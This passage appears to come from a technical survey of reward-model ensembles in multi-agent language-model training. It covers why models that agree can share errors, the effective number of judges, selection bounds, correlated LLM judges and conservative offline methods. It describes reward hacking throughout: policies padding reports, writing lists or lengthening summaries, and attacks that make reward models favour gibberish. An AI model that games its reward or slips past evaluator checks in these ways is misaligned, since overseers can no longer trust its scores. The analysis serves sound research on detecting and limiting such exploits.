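Developers must also decide whether to combine the scores before or after working out each agent's credit. Suppose two reward models score a team's work at 6 and 5, and score it at 3 and 4.5 without one agent's contribution. Taking the minimum first gives that agent a credit of 5 − 3 = 2. Working out the credit separately for each model gives 3 and 0.5, with a minimum of 0.5. The second order is more cautious, and it cancels any constant that a model adds to all its scores for a task. With the mean, both orders give the same result. It is unclear which order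 works better in training.

Caution can also make it harder for agents to coordinate. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that cautious agents can settle for a poor joint solution because they adapt too carefully to a partner's unreliable behaviour, and it reports better coordination from optimistic agents. A penalty on disagreement could have a similar effect. Suppose three reward models each give a two-agent team's current plan a score of 4. If one agent switches to a new approach, the scores become 7, 4 and 1, and if both switch, they become 10, 8 and 6. The first switch leaves the mean score unchanged, and the second raises it by 4 points. With the variance penalty at λ = 0.5, the first switch lowers the score by 3 points, so agents that change one at a time may never reach the better plan.

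Whether the reward models stay fixed also matters. MAGPIE updates its reward models with 300 new comparisons per agent every 500 training iterations, the case that Coste and colleagues left open. New comparisons might correct errors that an ensemble misses, or make an ensemble unnecessary.

The teams of language models that Liu and colleagues trained would suit a first direct test. The written reward function that their comparisons were based on could also serve as the gold reward. Replacing their single reward model with five would show whether an ensemble can recover any of the 21 points that the group method lost on function calls.

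## Why reward models that agree can all be wrong

Whether five reward models would recover any of those 21 points depends on how often they make the same mistake. Suppose three reward models score two reports that a team of agents might submit. The first report is padded, and all three models score it 5 points too high because of the padding. The second is sound, and the models give it different scores.

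| | Padded report | Sound report |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 3 | 6 |
| Members' scores | 8, 8, 8 | 7, 6, 5 |
| Mean | 8 | 6 |
| Minimum | 8 | 5 |
| Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 | 8 | 5.67 |

The padded report ranks first under all three ways of combining the scores. Its lead is wider under the two conservative methods than under the mean, because they take points off the report that the models disagree about.

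### Exploits that survived averaging

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for errors of this kind in policies trained on their most varied ensembles, whose five reward models were pretrained separately. Each experiment trained a single language model on a learned reward. Five habits became more pronounced during training, even though the policy was maximising the ensemble's mean reward.

| Task | Habit | Size of the change |
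|---|---|---|
| Digital assistant | Answering with a list | From about 8% of answers in the preference data to about 50% |
| Reddit summaries | Writing more | Length doubled |
| Reddit summaries | Copying from the post | Longest text shared with the post doubled |
| Factual news summaries | Writing less | Length fell rapidly |
| Factual news summaries | Leaving out numbers | Share of numbers fell rapidly |

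Some of these habits had little basis in the preference data. Lists made up roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. Preferred Reddit summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, yet summary length doubled during training. For the news summaries, the reward models scored whether a summary followed from the article, and a short, vague summary is less likely to contain an error. Ensembles helped little on this task, whether or not their members were pretrained separately. The researchers suspect that every reward model led the policy to the same simple strategy.

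The results on lists are slightly weaker evidence against ensembles than they seem. For three of the five members, policies trained on that member alone used lists in about 50% of their outputs. The other two members may have rewarded lists less, so using the minimum score might have limited the use of lists. The comparison used only the mean, which can be high when most members are wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failure to how reward models behave far from their training data. Ensemble members tend to disagree about close calls, but they can all confidently extend the same trend to outputs unlike any in their training data. Suppose three reward models were trained on summaries of about 30 words, where the longer ones were slightly better. They add 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 points for each extra word, so an 80-word summary gets a bonus of 2.0, 2.5 or 3.0 points. The models disagree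 about the size of the bonus, but the minimum is still 2.0 and the uncertainty-weighted bonus with λ = 0.5 is 2.42, so a policy that maximises either score will write longer summaries.

### Shared and separate error

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, by Afrin and Shihab (2026), puts the problem in mathematical form. Let q be the true quality of an output. In the simplest version of the theory, reward model j gives it the score

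rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ,

where c is the shared error, which all members make together, and uⱼ is the member's separate error. Both vary from one output to the next and average zero. A constant that a model adds to every answer for a task doesn't matter here, since it cannot change which answer wins.

Suppose the total error of each model has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The shared error then has variance ρσ², and each separate error has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging J models leaves the shared error as it was and divides the variance of the separate errors by J. The error of the mean score therefore has variance

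ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If the models were independent, the variance would be σ²/J. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent judges that would do as well as the actual ensemble, called the effective number of judges:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

With five reward models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 5/3, or 1.67.

| Correlation of errors | 3 models | 5 models | 10 models | Limit |
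|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.08 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.33 |

As an ensemble grows, the number of independent reward models it is equivalent to approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand reward models are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones, so a developer would gain more from lowering the correlation to 0.25 than from doubling the ensemble.

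Disagreement among reward models depends only on the errors they don't share. For J models whose errors each have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the expected variance of their scores is (1 − ρ)σ²(J − 1)/J. An ensemble that disagrees ten times as much as another can therefore be far more accurate. For example, suppose two ensembles each have five models and σ² = 1. In the one with ρ = 0.9, the disagreement averages 0.08 and the error of the mean score has variance 0.92. In the one with ρ = 0, the disagreement averages 0.8 and the error has variance 0.2.

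Disagreement within an ensemble can't pick out the bad outputs if the models' errors are normally distributed and equally correlated between every pair of models. The error of the mean score is then statistically independent of the disagreement, so the models disagree no more about a badly overrated output than about one they score correctly.

Sometimes, though, one reward model overrates an output far more than the others do, as probably happened in Coste and colleagues' experiments. This raises both the mean and the spread of the ensemble's scores. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured how disagreement between two reward models correlated with response quality, as scored by a larger model. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses written specifically to split the two models. Disagreement seems to be a good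 sign of extreme errors that the models don't share, but otherwise a poor guide to quality.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the members' scores can measure their shared error. The proof takes one line of algebra. Pick any function h that assigns a number to each output. Replace the true quality q by q + h, and replace the shared error c by c − h. Each score becomes

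(q + h) + (c − h) + uⱼ = q + c + uⱼ,

which is the score it had before. (The function must average zero over the outputs, so that the shared error still does.)

The padded report would get scores of 8, 8 and 8 if its quality were 8 and the models were right, or if its quality were 3 and they all overrated it by 5. The same holds for the whole dataset, so a developer cannot tell the two cases apart using any statistic computed from the scores, including averages, minimums, variances and correlations between models. Adding more reward models or using a cleverer formula would not help.

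The proof leaves two ways to separate shared errors from quality. One is to measure quality using something outside the ensemble. The other is to make an assumption about what shared errors look like, as some statistical methods do, but their results are only as reliable as that assumption.

People can often find problems by reading the outputs that they couldn't find from the reward scores alone. Eisenstein and colleagues found the policy's habit of writing lists by counting lists in its answers and in the preference data. The reward models' scores for those answers would not have revealed the problem. But a reader has to suspect a particular habit before counting it, and there are many more possible habits to check when a team of agents exchanges long messages.

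### How much error a search can find

A shared error does limited harm until something searches for it. In best-of-K selection, the winner tends to be an output that the reward models overrate. Let v be the variance of the error of the mean score. Afrin and Shihab prove that the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most

√(2v log K)

on average, not counting any constant offset. The proof bounds the largest of the K errors. For any positive number t, the average of the largest error is at most (log K)/t + tv/2, provided that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with variance v. Choosing t = √(2 log K / v) makes this as small as possible and gives the bound.

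With σ² = 1, five reward models and a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.6. For 16 drafts, the bound is 1.82, compared with 2.35 for a single reward model and 1.05 for five independent ones. An infinitely large ensemble with the same correlation would still have a bound of 1.67.

In this example, most of the error that remains after selection is shared by all five models. In the bell-curve model, shared error makes up, on average, a fraction ρσ²/v of the error in the mean score, which here is 0.5/0.6, or 83%. If the winner's mean score is 1.8 too high, about 1.5 of that is shared error.

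The bound on how much quality is lost compared with the best of the K drafts is twice as large, 2√(2v log K), because errors can both raise the winner's score and lower the best draft's score.

The paper has no version of this bound for teams, but one follows from the same argument. Suppose n agents each write K drafts of their part of a task, and a search scores every combination. There are Kⁿ combinations, and log Kⁿ = n log K, so the bound becomes

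√(2vn log K).

The bound grows in proportion to √n, where n is the number of agents. With v = 0.6 and K = 16 drafts per agent, it is 1.82 for one agent, 3.16 for three agents (4,096 combinations) and 5.16 for eight. The combinations share drafts, so their errors are not independent, but the proof does not require independence. However, v must describe the errors on joint outputs, and a variance estimated from separate answers may be too low.

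This is an upper bound, and how close a team comes to it depends on where the error arises. Suppose the total error is a sum of independent bell-curve errors of equal size, one for each agent's draft. The search can then choose the most overrated draft from each agent separately, and the largest error grows as √n, from an average of 1.37 for one agent to 2.37 for three. If the reward models' error depends only on the agent that writes the final answer, the other agents' drafts add no error, and the average stays at 1.37. The number of agents also doesn't enter the bound directly if the team draws 16 complete joint attempts and keeps the best, because the search then covers only 16 candidates.

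The bound is useless when it exceeds the quality gap between the best and worst combinations. If that gap is 2 points, no choice can lose more than 2, so a bound of 6.3 for three agents adds no information. Afrin and Shihab's own tests suggest that this will be common. In 120 simulated settings with bell-curve errors, the winner's average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. They also tried to certify a limit on the loss for real reward models, using 80 pairs of answers to school math problems to estimate the error. In all 855 cases, the certified limit was no lower than the largest possible loss, and they estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

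The formula can also be too optimistic if someone uses the ordinary variance for errors that do not resemble a bell curve. Suppose the reward models give one output in 10,000 an unearned 10 points, because it is nonsense that happens to trigger a high score, and make no other mistakes. The variance is only 0.01, and the formula gives 0.43 for 10,000 draws. But the chance of drawing at least one of these outputs is 63%, and the unearned 10 points would usually make it the highest-scoring output.

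The bound still holds when a search adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay within the same limits at every step. Errors tend to grow during policy training, so a variance measured beforehand may be a poor estimate of the variance on the final outputs.

### An audit of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab measured the effective number of judges for four reward models from three model families, on answers by two small language models. The effective number was 1.56 for one answering model and 1.49 for the other, which corresponds to correlations a little above 0.5.

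These figures may be too low. The researchers had no true quality scores for this test, so they measured error as the difference from another reward model's scores. When that reference model is wrong about an answer, all four models appear to make the same error. The paper proves that noise in the reference scores looks exactly like shared error, and the effect can be large. If the four reward models and the reference model all had independent errors of variance 1, the measured correlation would be 0.5 and the effective number of judges would be 1.6. The audit's figures are therefore compatible with either substantial shared error or hardly any.

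A second test used school math problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and at least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Selecting answers by the mean score of five reward models gave a correct answer for 12 problems. Using the minimum score, penalizing disagreement, and weighting the models based on their correlations each gave 13. A method designed to remove shared errors gave 11, and the single reward model that had performed best on separate data gave 9.

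On average, an ensemble of five reward models selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it overrated its selections by less. The test did not show that any weighting rule was better than the plain mean, but a difference of one problem in 120 would hardly be enough to show it. The answering model was also weak, with only 3% of its answers correct, and no model was trained on the scores. Coste and colleagues found that the conservative scores did better than the mean under much heavier optimisation, which this audit does not contradict.

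### What a larger ensemble converges to

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) considers a single policy that maximizes the mean of n reward models minus a KL penalty. It proves that if the reward models are independent draws from one distribution and are right on average, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the true reward as n grows. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many reward models halves it.

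In practice, the assumption that the models are right on average fails, while the assumption that they are independent is easier to defend. If a developer trains many reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, each one is an independent draw from the models that this training procedure could produce. But if the comparisons or the pretraining lead most runs to overrate lists, the average over all possible runs overrates lists too. In Afrin and Shihab's notation, that average is q + c, and a larger ensemble only brings the mean score closer to it. With enough reward models like those that scored the padded report, the ensemble's mean score would be very close to 8.

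Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that when the members share a bias, the policy converges to the one that maximizes the biased average. They offer this as an explanation for the exploits that survived in Eisenstein and colleagues' study, and the two theories agree. The 1/√n rate describes how fast the separate errors disappear and does not apply to the shared error.

Their analysis also shows how training magnifies an error that averaging does not remove. The optimal policy multiplies an output's original probability by e^(r/η), where r is its reward and η is the coefficient of the KL penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If all members overrate one output by 1 point, its probability relative to a correctly scored output is e^(1/η) times too high. This factor is 2.7 for η = 1 and 148 for η = 0.2, regardless of the ensemble's size.

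Even with unbiased models, the proof may guarantee little for a realistic ensemble. Its worst-case constant is e^(2B/η)/η, where B is the largest absolute value a reward can have. For rewards between −1 and 1 and η = 0.1, this is about 4.9 billion. Dividing it by the square root of the number of models still leaves about 2.2 billion for 5 models and 69 million for 5,000. The true constant may be far smaller, but the paper reports no ensemble experiments that would show this.

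### Judges from different companies

If ensemble members share errors because they share data and pretraining, models from different companies should share fewer. Several studies have tested this with language models that answer questions or act as judges. The results apply to reward models only by analogy, because the studies used general-purpose models and did not train anything on the judges' verdicts.

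*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On three sets of language problems, the correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. On the fourth, RewardBench, the judges had to pick the better of two responses. The table compares the accuracy of the panel's majority vote with that of its best member and with the accuracy a simulation predicts for independent judges of the same quality. All figures except the effective votes are percentages.

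| Problems | Effective votes out of nine | Panel | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one statement follow from another? (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| The same question, other texts (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| Which explanation fits better? (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| Which response is better? (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

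On MNLI, the nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so adding more similar judges could never make the panel worth more than about 2.6 independent ones. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, too often for a developer to treat a unanimous answer as near-certain. Independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel became more accurate when any one of six judges was removed.

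Using judges from different companies reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly. The correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The three pairs with the most correlated errors each combined judges from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. A panel with only the best judge from each family had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel. Asking the judges to reason step by step also raised the correlation. These results suggest that an ensemble built on existing models from different companies would gain less than one might expect from Eisenstein and colleagues' results with separate pretraining runs.

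Kohli also tried cleverer ways of combining the votes. The consistently effective methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and the performance predicted for independent judges. A method that used the correlations directly closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

The comparison with the best single judge is slightly unfair to panels, because identifying that judge requires the correct answers. Some of the correlation also comes from the problems, since hard or ambiguous ones lead every judge to make mistakes. Kohli estimated the same measure for people by drawing ten of the human labels for each problem at random. These independent draws were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice the figure for the nine models, so difficult problems explain only part of the shortfall.

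Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger group of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%, though even unrelated models would agree more often than that, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate of agreement was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

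Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, still chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They measured agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time already agree on at least 81% of questions. Replacing every member of an ensemble with a stronger model may therefore reduce the total number of errors but make the remaining errors more correlated.

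A judge also tends to overrate models similar to itself. Kim and colleagues used each of several models as the answer key for the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Models more similar to the judge got higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because more accurate models resemble good judges more, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and only 67% of a large Llama model's. But the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% correct against the small Qwen model's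 41%.

In a team of language models, the reward models can all be wrong together whenever they derive from the same model as the agents, or from similar ones. An agent can make a mistake that its teammates fail to detect and the reward models score highly. This can happen without any agent searching for an exploit, because the reward models tend to miss the mistakes that the team ordinarily makes.

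### Training reward models on their failures

Developers can also look for a reward model's errors before a policy exploits them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed training agents to find weaknesses in a reward model. A user would then review the failures and add them to the training data. The paper warned that this might require too much data to be practical.

Bukharin and colleagues automated the review by using a second reward model. They train an attacking policy to write responses that the target model scores highly and the second model scores poorly. If R₁ and R₂ are the two scores, the attacker earns

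R₁ − λR₂,

with λ typically above 1, as long as R₁ is higher than the target model's average score for ordinary responses. Otherwise it earns R₁ minus a large constant. The researchers then add about 1,000 of the successful attacks to the preference data, each as the rejected response in a pair with an ordinary one, and train the reward model again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

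The attacks succeeded against three of the strongest reward models available at the time. Human annotators confirmed that the reward model had preferred the worse response in between 79% and 100% of the attacks. One model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the question, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest, with 340 billion parameters, to responses without punctuation. An attack on one model rarely worked on another.

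A single language model trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained on an ordinary reward model. In the test that used a larger model to measure quality, the method did at least as well as using an ensemble's mean reward, with or without a penalty for disagreement. It needed about three times the compute of ordinary training.

But the attack searches for responses that the models disagree on, so it finds errors they don't share. With λ = 2, a response that the two models score 8 and 1 gives the attacker a reward of 6. The padded report, which both score 8, gives it −8. The attacker learns to avoid errors that the two models share, so the low transfer between models partly results from how the attack works. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss responses that all the reward models wrongly rate highly.

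*ARES* (2026) targets prompts on which a language model misbehaves and its reward model fails to penalise the misbehaviour, and it repairs both models. Repeated rounds reduced the share of attacks that exposed a weakness from 63.5% to 4.3%. This large improvement covers only weaknesses that the attacks can reach and the evaluation's judge can detect. The developers checked the judge against people and other judges, and they express confidence in it only for the models and safety topics they tested.

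These methods attack reward models with one response at a time. To find an error that requires two agents, such as a false claim that gets a high reward only when a teammate confirms it, an attacker would have to write both agents' messages.

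## Conservative objectives and missing data about joint behaviour

Errors that depend on two agents are hard to find partly because few datasets contain the combinations that trigger them. Eight agents with ten possible actions each have 100 million joint actions, and any set of comparisons covers only a tiny part of them. Taking the minimum of an ensemble's scores, or penalising their variance, helps only if the members disagree about the missing combinations. Another kind of conservative objective lowers the estimated value of behaviour that is rare in the data, even if all the reward models score it highly.

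### Pessimism with one agent

Suppose a developer has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. Let V(π) be the true value of a policy π, V̂(π) an estimate from the data, and b(π) a margin that the estimate's error never exceeds. The margin is small for behaviour that is common in the data and large for behaviour that is missing. A pessimistic method chooses the policy with the highest lower estimate, V̂(π) − b(π). If π̂ is the policy it chooses and π* is the best policy, then

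V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − b(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − b(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2b(π*).

The true value of π̂ cannot lie below its lower estimate, no other policy has a higher lower estimate, and the estimate for π* is at most b(π*) too low. The loss therefore depends only on how well the data cover the best policy, even if they cover other policies poorly. For example, suppose a well-covered policy has an estimate of 5 and a margin of 0.5, while a nearly unseen policy has an estimate of 9 and a margin of 8. Subtracting the margins gives lower estimates of 4.5 and 1, so the method picks the well-covered policy.

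With preference data, the margin depends on how the compared trajectories differ. Zhang and colleagues describe each trajectory by a list of numerical features and assume that the reward is a linear function of them. A comparison then provides information only about the features in which its two trajectories differ, so a thousand comparisons between nearly identical trajectories provide very little, even if all the trajectories are excellent.

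### Two games with the same data

The guarantee does not hold when agents have separate rewards and the target is a Nash equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues show this with two small games, which they write with one player maximising a number and the other minimising it. In the equivalent version below, agent A chooses a1 or a2, agent B chooses b1 or b2, and each cell gives A's payoff followed by B's.

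| Joint action | In the data? | Payoffs in game 1 | Payoffs in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a1, b1) | Yes | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (a1, b2) | No | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| (a2, b1) | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| (a2, b2) | Yes | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In game 1, only (a1, b1) is an equilibrium. Either agent would fall from 0.5 to 0 by deviating from it alone, while at (a2, b2) either agent could rise to 1 by switching alone. In game 2, only (a2, b2) is an equilibrium. The dataset contains both equilibria, but it would be the same for either game, so no method can tell from the data which game the agents are playing.

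No compromise between the two answers works well either. The Nash gap of a joint policy is the sum of what each agent could gain by changing its own policy alone, and it is zero at an equilibrium. Suppose A plays a1 with probability p and B plays b1 with probability q. In game 1, a1 always gives A 0.5 more reward than a2, and b1 always gives B 0.5 more than b2, so the gap is 0.5(1 − p) + 0.5(1 − q). In game 2, a2 and b2 are better by the same amount, so the gap is 0.5p + 0.5q. The two gaps add to 1, so every joint policy has a gap of at least 0.5 in one of the games.

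More data of the same kind would not help distinguish the games. Comparisons between the two recorded pairs show only that their payoffs are equal, not what those payoffs are, but even knowing the exact payoffs of both pairs would not be enough.

### Unilateral coverage

The data contain no record of one agent changing its action while the other does not. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding these cases is enough. If a dataset covers a Nash equilibrium and every change one agent alone could make to it, some method can find an approximate equilibrium, and the approximation improves as the coverage does.

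The method needs two kinds of estimate. For each joint policy, it computes a low estimate of what each agent gets by following the policy and a high estimate of what that agent could get by deviating. The differences add up to an estimated gap, which is very probably at least as large as the true one. The method then picks the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap, so that

true gap of the chosen policy ≤ its estimated gap ≤ estimated gap of the equilibrium.

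The equilibrium's true gap is zero, so its estimated gap consists only of error margins. These margins are for the equilibrium and for deviations from it by a single agent, which are exactly what the data cover.

Using low estimates everywhere would be a mistake. In the two games above, assuming 0 for every missing payoff would make both recorded pairs look like equilibria, because no agent would appear to gain by deviating. Assuming that a deviating agent might get 1 gives both pairs an estimated gap of 1, which correctly shows that the data do not establish that either pair is an equilibrium.

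Unilateral coverage requires far less than complete data. In a one-step game with eight agents and ten actions each, an equilibrium without randomisation has 72 one-agent deviations, so the dataset needs only 73 of the 100 million joint actions. However, a developer who does not yet know the equilibrium cannot check whether the dataset includes it and its deviations. The method in the proof must also search all joint policies, which is too slow for practical use.

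The counterexample does not apply to a team with one shared reward and a central controller. The controller can treat each joint action as a single action, so the single-agent guarantee applies. If both recorded pairs give the team a reward of 0.5, the controller can choose either and be sure of 0.5. A missing pair might give a higher reward, but the team does no worse than the behaviour in its data. If the agents choose separately, however, A may pick a1 because of one recorded pair while B picks b2 because of the other, and the resulting pair is not in the data.

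### What Zhang and colleagues' experiments show

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of coverage by training small teams on learned rewards. A program, rather than people, generated the preferences by comparing the true returns of two trajectories and adding some randomness. The datasets mixed four kinds of play: expert teams, weaker "rookie" teams, teams acting at random, and teams in which one rookie joined otherwise expert players. Each task's datasets were the same size, so adding any other kind of play meant including less expert play.

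The table shows average returns on three tasks. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and serve dishes. In Reference, each of two agents must reach a target that only its partner can see at first. In Spread, the agents must cover several landmarks without colliding. Higher returns are better, so negative returns are better when they are closer to zero.

| Data | Overcooked | Reference | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
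| Expert only | 3 ± 7 | −28.97 | −21.01 |
| Expert and random, 3:1 | 35 ± 55 | −18.80 | −20.98 |
| Expert, one-agent deviations and random, 2:1:1 | 222 ± 27 | −18.80 | −21.03 |
| All four kinds equally | 239 ± 4 | −18.89 | −21.16 |

Part of the pattern in the Overcooked results, which look like strong support for unilateral coverage, has a simpler explanation. A reward model learns from differences between trajectories, and expert teams all play in much the same way. In Reference, the reward model trained only on expert play gave nearly uninformative predictions. Adding random play fixed this completely, and adding one-agent deviations brought no further improvement. Random play does little to cover one-agent deviations from an expert policy, so the improvement in Reference seems to have come from the contrast between trajectories.

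The jump from 35 to 222 in Overcooked fits the coverage explanation better. But a team with one rookie plays better than a random team and worse than an expert one, so its trajectories may instead help by teaching the reward model finer distinctions. A dataset of expert, rookie and random teams, with no one-agent deviations, would help to separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues used rookie teams only in the mixture that included such deviations. The experiments also do not test the equilibrium problem in the two-by-two games, because the tasks are cooperative and training maximised the sum of the agents' learned rewards.

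The pessimism in these experiments was a penalty for unusual actions. Zhang and colleagues trained an imitation model π_b to predict the recorded actions, then added β · log π_b(s, a) to the learned reward at each step. In Overcooked, with the most varied data, the return was 0 without this term, 150 with β = 1, 239 with β = 10 and 240 with β = 100. In Tag, a chasing game, the return rose from 4 without the term to 29 with β = 10.

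It is less clear how much the learned reward contributed. Zhang and colleagues capped the penalty at 10 points per step. With β = 10, any action that the imitation model considers less than 37% likely receives the full penalty, because log 0.37 is about −1. The agents therefore have a strong incentive to copy the most common recorded action. In Overcooked, the step-by-step reward predictions had a mean squared error of 2.04 after standardisation, about the same as the 2 expected from predictions unrelated to the true reward. Zhang and colleagues point out that rewarding a team for cooking a dish or for serving it gives nearly the same total, even though the rewards differ greatly at individual steps, so the reward model may still have been useful. Training with the penalty but without the learned reward would show how much the learned reward helped.

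Larger teams were harder to train. In Spread, a four-agent team trained on data with one-agent deviations scored −31.1 per agent, far better than the −50.8 of a random team. With seven agents, the trained team scored −25.5 and the random team −23.6.

### A penalty that grows with the team

Caution can itself do harm when a penalty treats the whole team as one large agent. Shao, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem with teams that learned from recorded rewards, without a reward model. They started from conservative Q-learning, a single-agent method that estimates the long-run value of each action. It pushes down the values of actions that the current policy prefers and pushes up the values of recorded actions. The strength of the resulting pessimism depends on

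D = average of (π(a)/β(a) − 1) over actions a from the policy,

where π(a) is the policy's probability of an action and β(a) is its probability in the data. (This β is a policy, unlike the penalty weight above.) A policy that always takes an action recorded half the time has D = 1/0.5 − 1 = 1.

If the agents act independently, their probabilities multiply, and so do the ratios:

1 + D(team) = (1 + D₁)(1 + D₂) … (1 + Dₙ).

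With D = 1 for every agent, the team's penalty is 3 with two agents, 31 with five and 1,023 with ten. Each agent's behaviour is no more unusual in a larger team, but the joint action becomes rare in the data. A penalty this large can obscure the differences between good and bad behaviour.

The method that Shao and colleagues propose, CFCQL, changes one agent's action at a time and keeps the recorded actions of the others. It then takes a weighted average of the individual penalties,

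D(counterfactual) = λ₁D₁ + … + λₙDₙ, where the weights λ add up to 1.

In the example, the counterfactual penalty stays at 1 for any number of agents. It is never larger than the joint penalty. Each factor 1 + Dᵢ is at least 1, so the product of the factors is at least as large as the largest factor, which is at least as large as any weighted average of them. Shao and colleagues also prove that the counterfactual penalty still keeps the estimated value below the true value if its overall strength is high enough.

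The two penalties have very different worst-case guarantees. Suppose each of n agents takes every possible action with probability at least ε in the data. Apart from sampling error and a common factor, the team can do worse than the best policy by up to 1/εⁿ − 1 under the joint penalty and up to 1/ε − 1 under the counterfactual one. With ε = 0.1 and five agents, these limits are 99,999 and 9. A developer could weaken the joint penalty overall, but its size varies so much between situations that a single setting would be too weak in some and too strong in others.

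Experiments support the theory. In a simple task where agents spaced themselves evenly along a line, performance with the joint penalty got much worse as the number of agents grew, while CFCQL's stayed roughly stable. The next table shows the percentage of StarCraft II battles won after training on recordings of mixed quality. Imitation means copying the recorded actions without using the rewards.

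| Battle | Agents | Joint penalty | CFCQL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 3 | 17 | 60 | 21 |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side | 5 | 67 | 84 | 44 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 5 | 1 | 76 | 21 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 6 | 1 | 49 | 27 |

Agents trained with the joint penalty won 67% of the time in one five-agent battle and 1% in the other, so the number of agents is not the only thing that matters. CFCQL also had little or no advantage on some datasets. With expert recordings, agents trained by imitation won 82% of the marine battles, compared with 84% for CFCQL. With mixed recordings, agents trained with another conservative method won 78%, slightly more than with CFCQL.

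The theory assumes that the recorded agents chose their actions independently, so any combination of individually common actions will eventually appear in the data. But agents that had learned to coordinate might produce (left, left) and (right, right) equally often and never (left, right), even though each action is common on its own.

### What a KL penalty can miss

A KL penalty grows more slowly than the joint penalty above because the agents' contributions are added instead of multiplied. However, it protects against reward errors only if very large errors are extremely rare.

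If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, they can raise the average score of a policy with a KL divergence of D from the reference by at most σ√(2D). If the errors instead have a heavy tail, huge ones are still rare but much more common than under a bell curve. For example, for every t above 1, a fraction 1/t³ of the reference policy's outputs might have scores that are at least t points too high. One output in a billion would then be overrated by 1,000 points or more, and these outputs would be overrated by 1,500 points on average.

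A policy can exploit these outputs while staying close to the reference. If it produces them 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 15 points, with a KL divergence from the reference of only 0.15. If the errors followed a bell curve with σ = 1, the same divergence would allow a gain of at most 0.55. The policy can gain more with less divergence by going further into the tail. If it produces outputs overrated by at least a million points 0.01% of the time, it gains about 150 points at a divergence of 0.003. However large the penalty per unit of divergence, a policy can reach any penalised score this way, even though almost all its outputs are ordinary and their true quality has hardly changed.

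Real reward models cannot give unlimited scores, and the simplest protection is a low maximum score. MAPoRL's verifier outputs probabilities between 0 and 1, so its score for an answer can never be more than 1 too high. At a KL divergence of 0.15, a policy can gain at most 0.27 on this scale, however the errors are distributed. Heavy tails are a greater concern for reward models whose scores have no fixed range.

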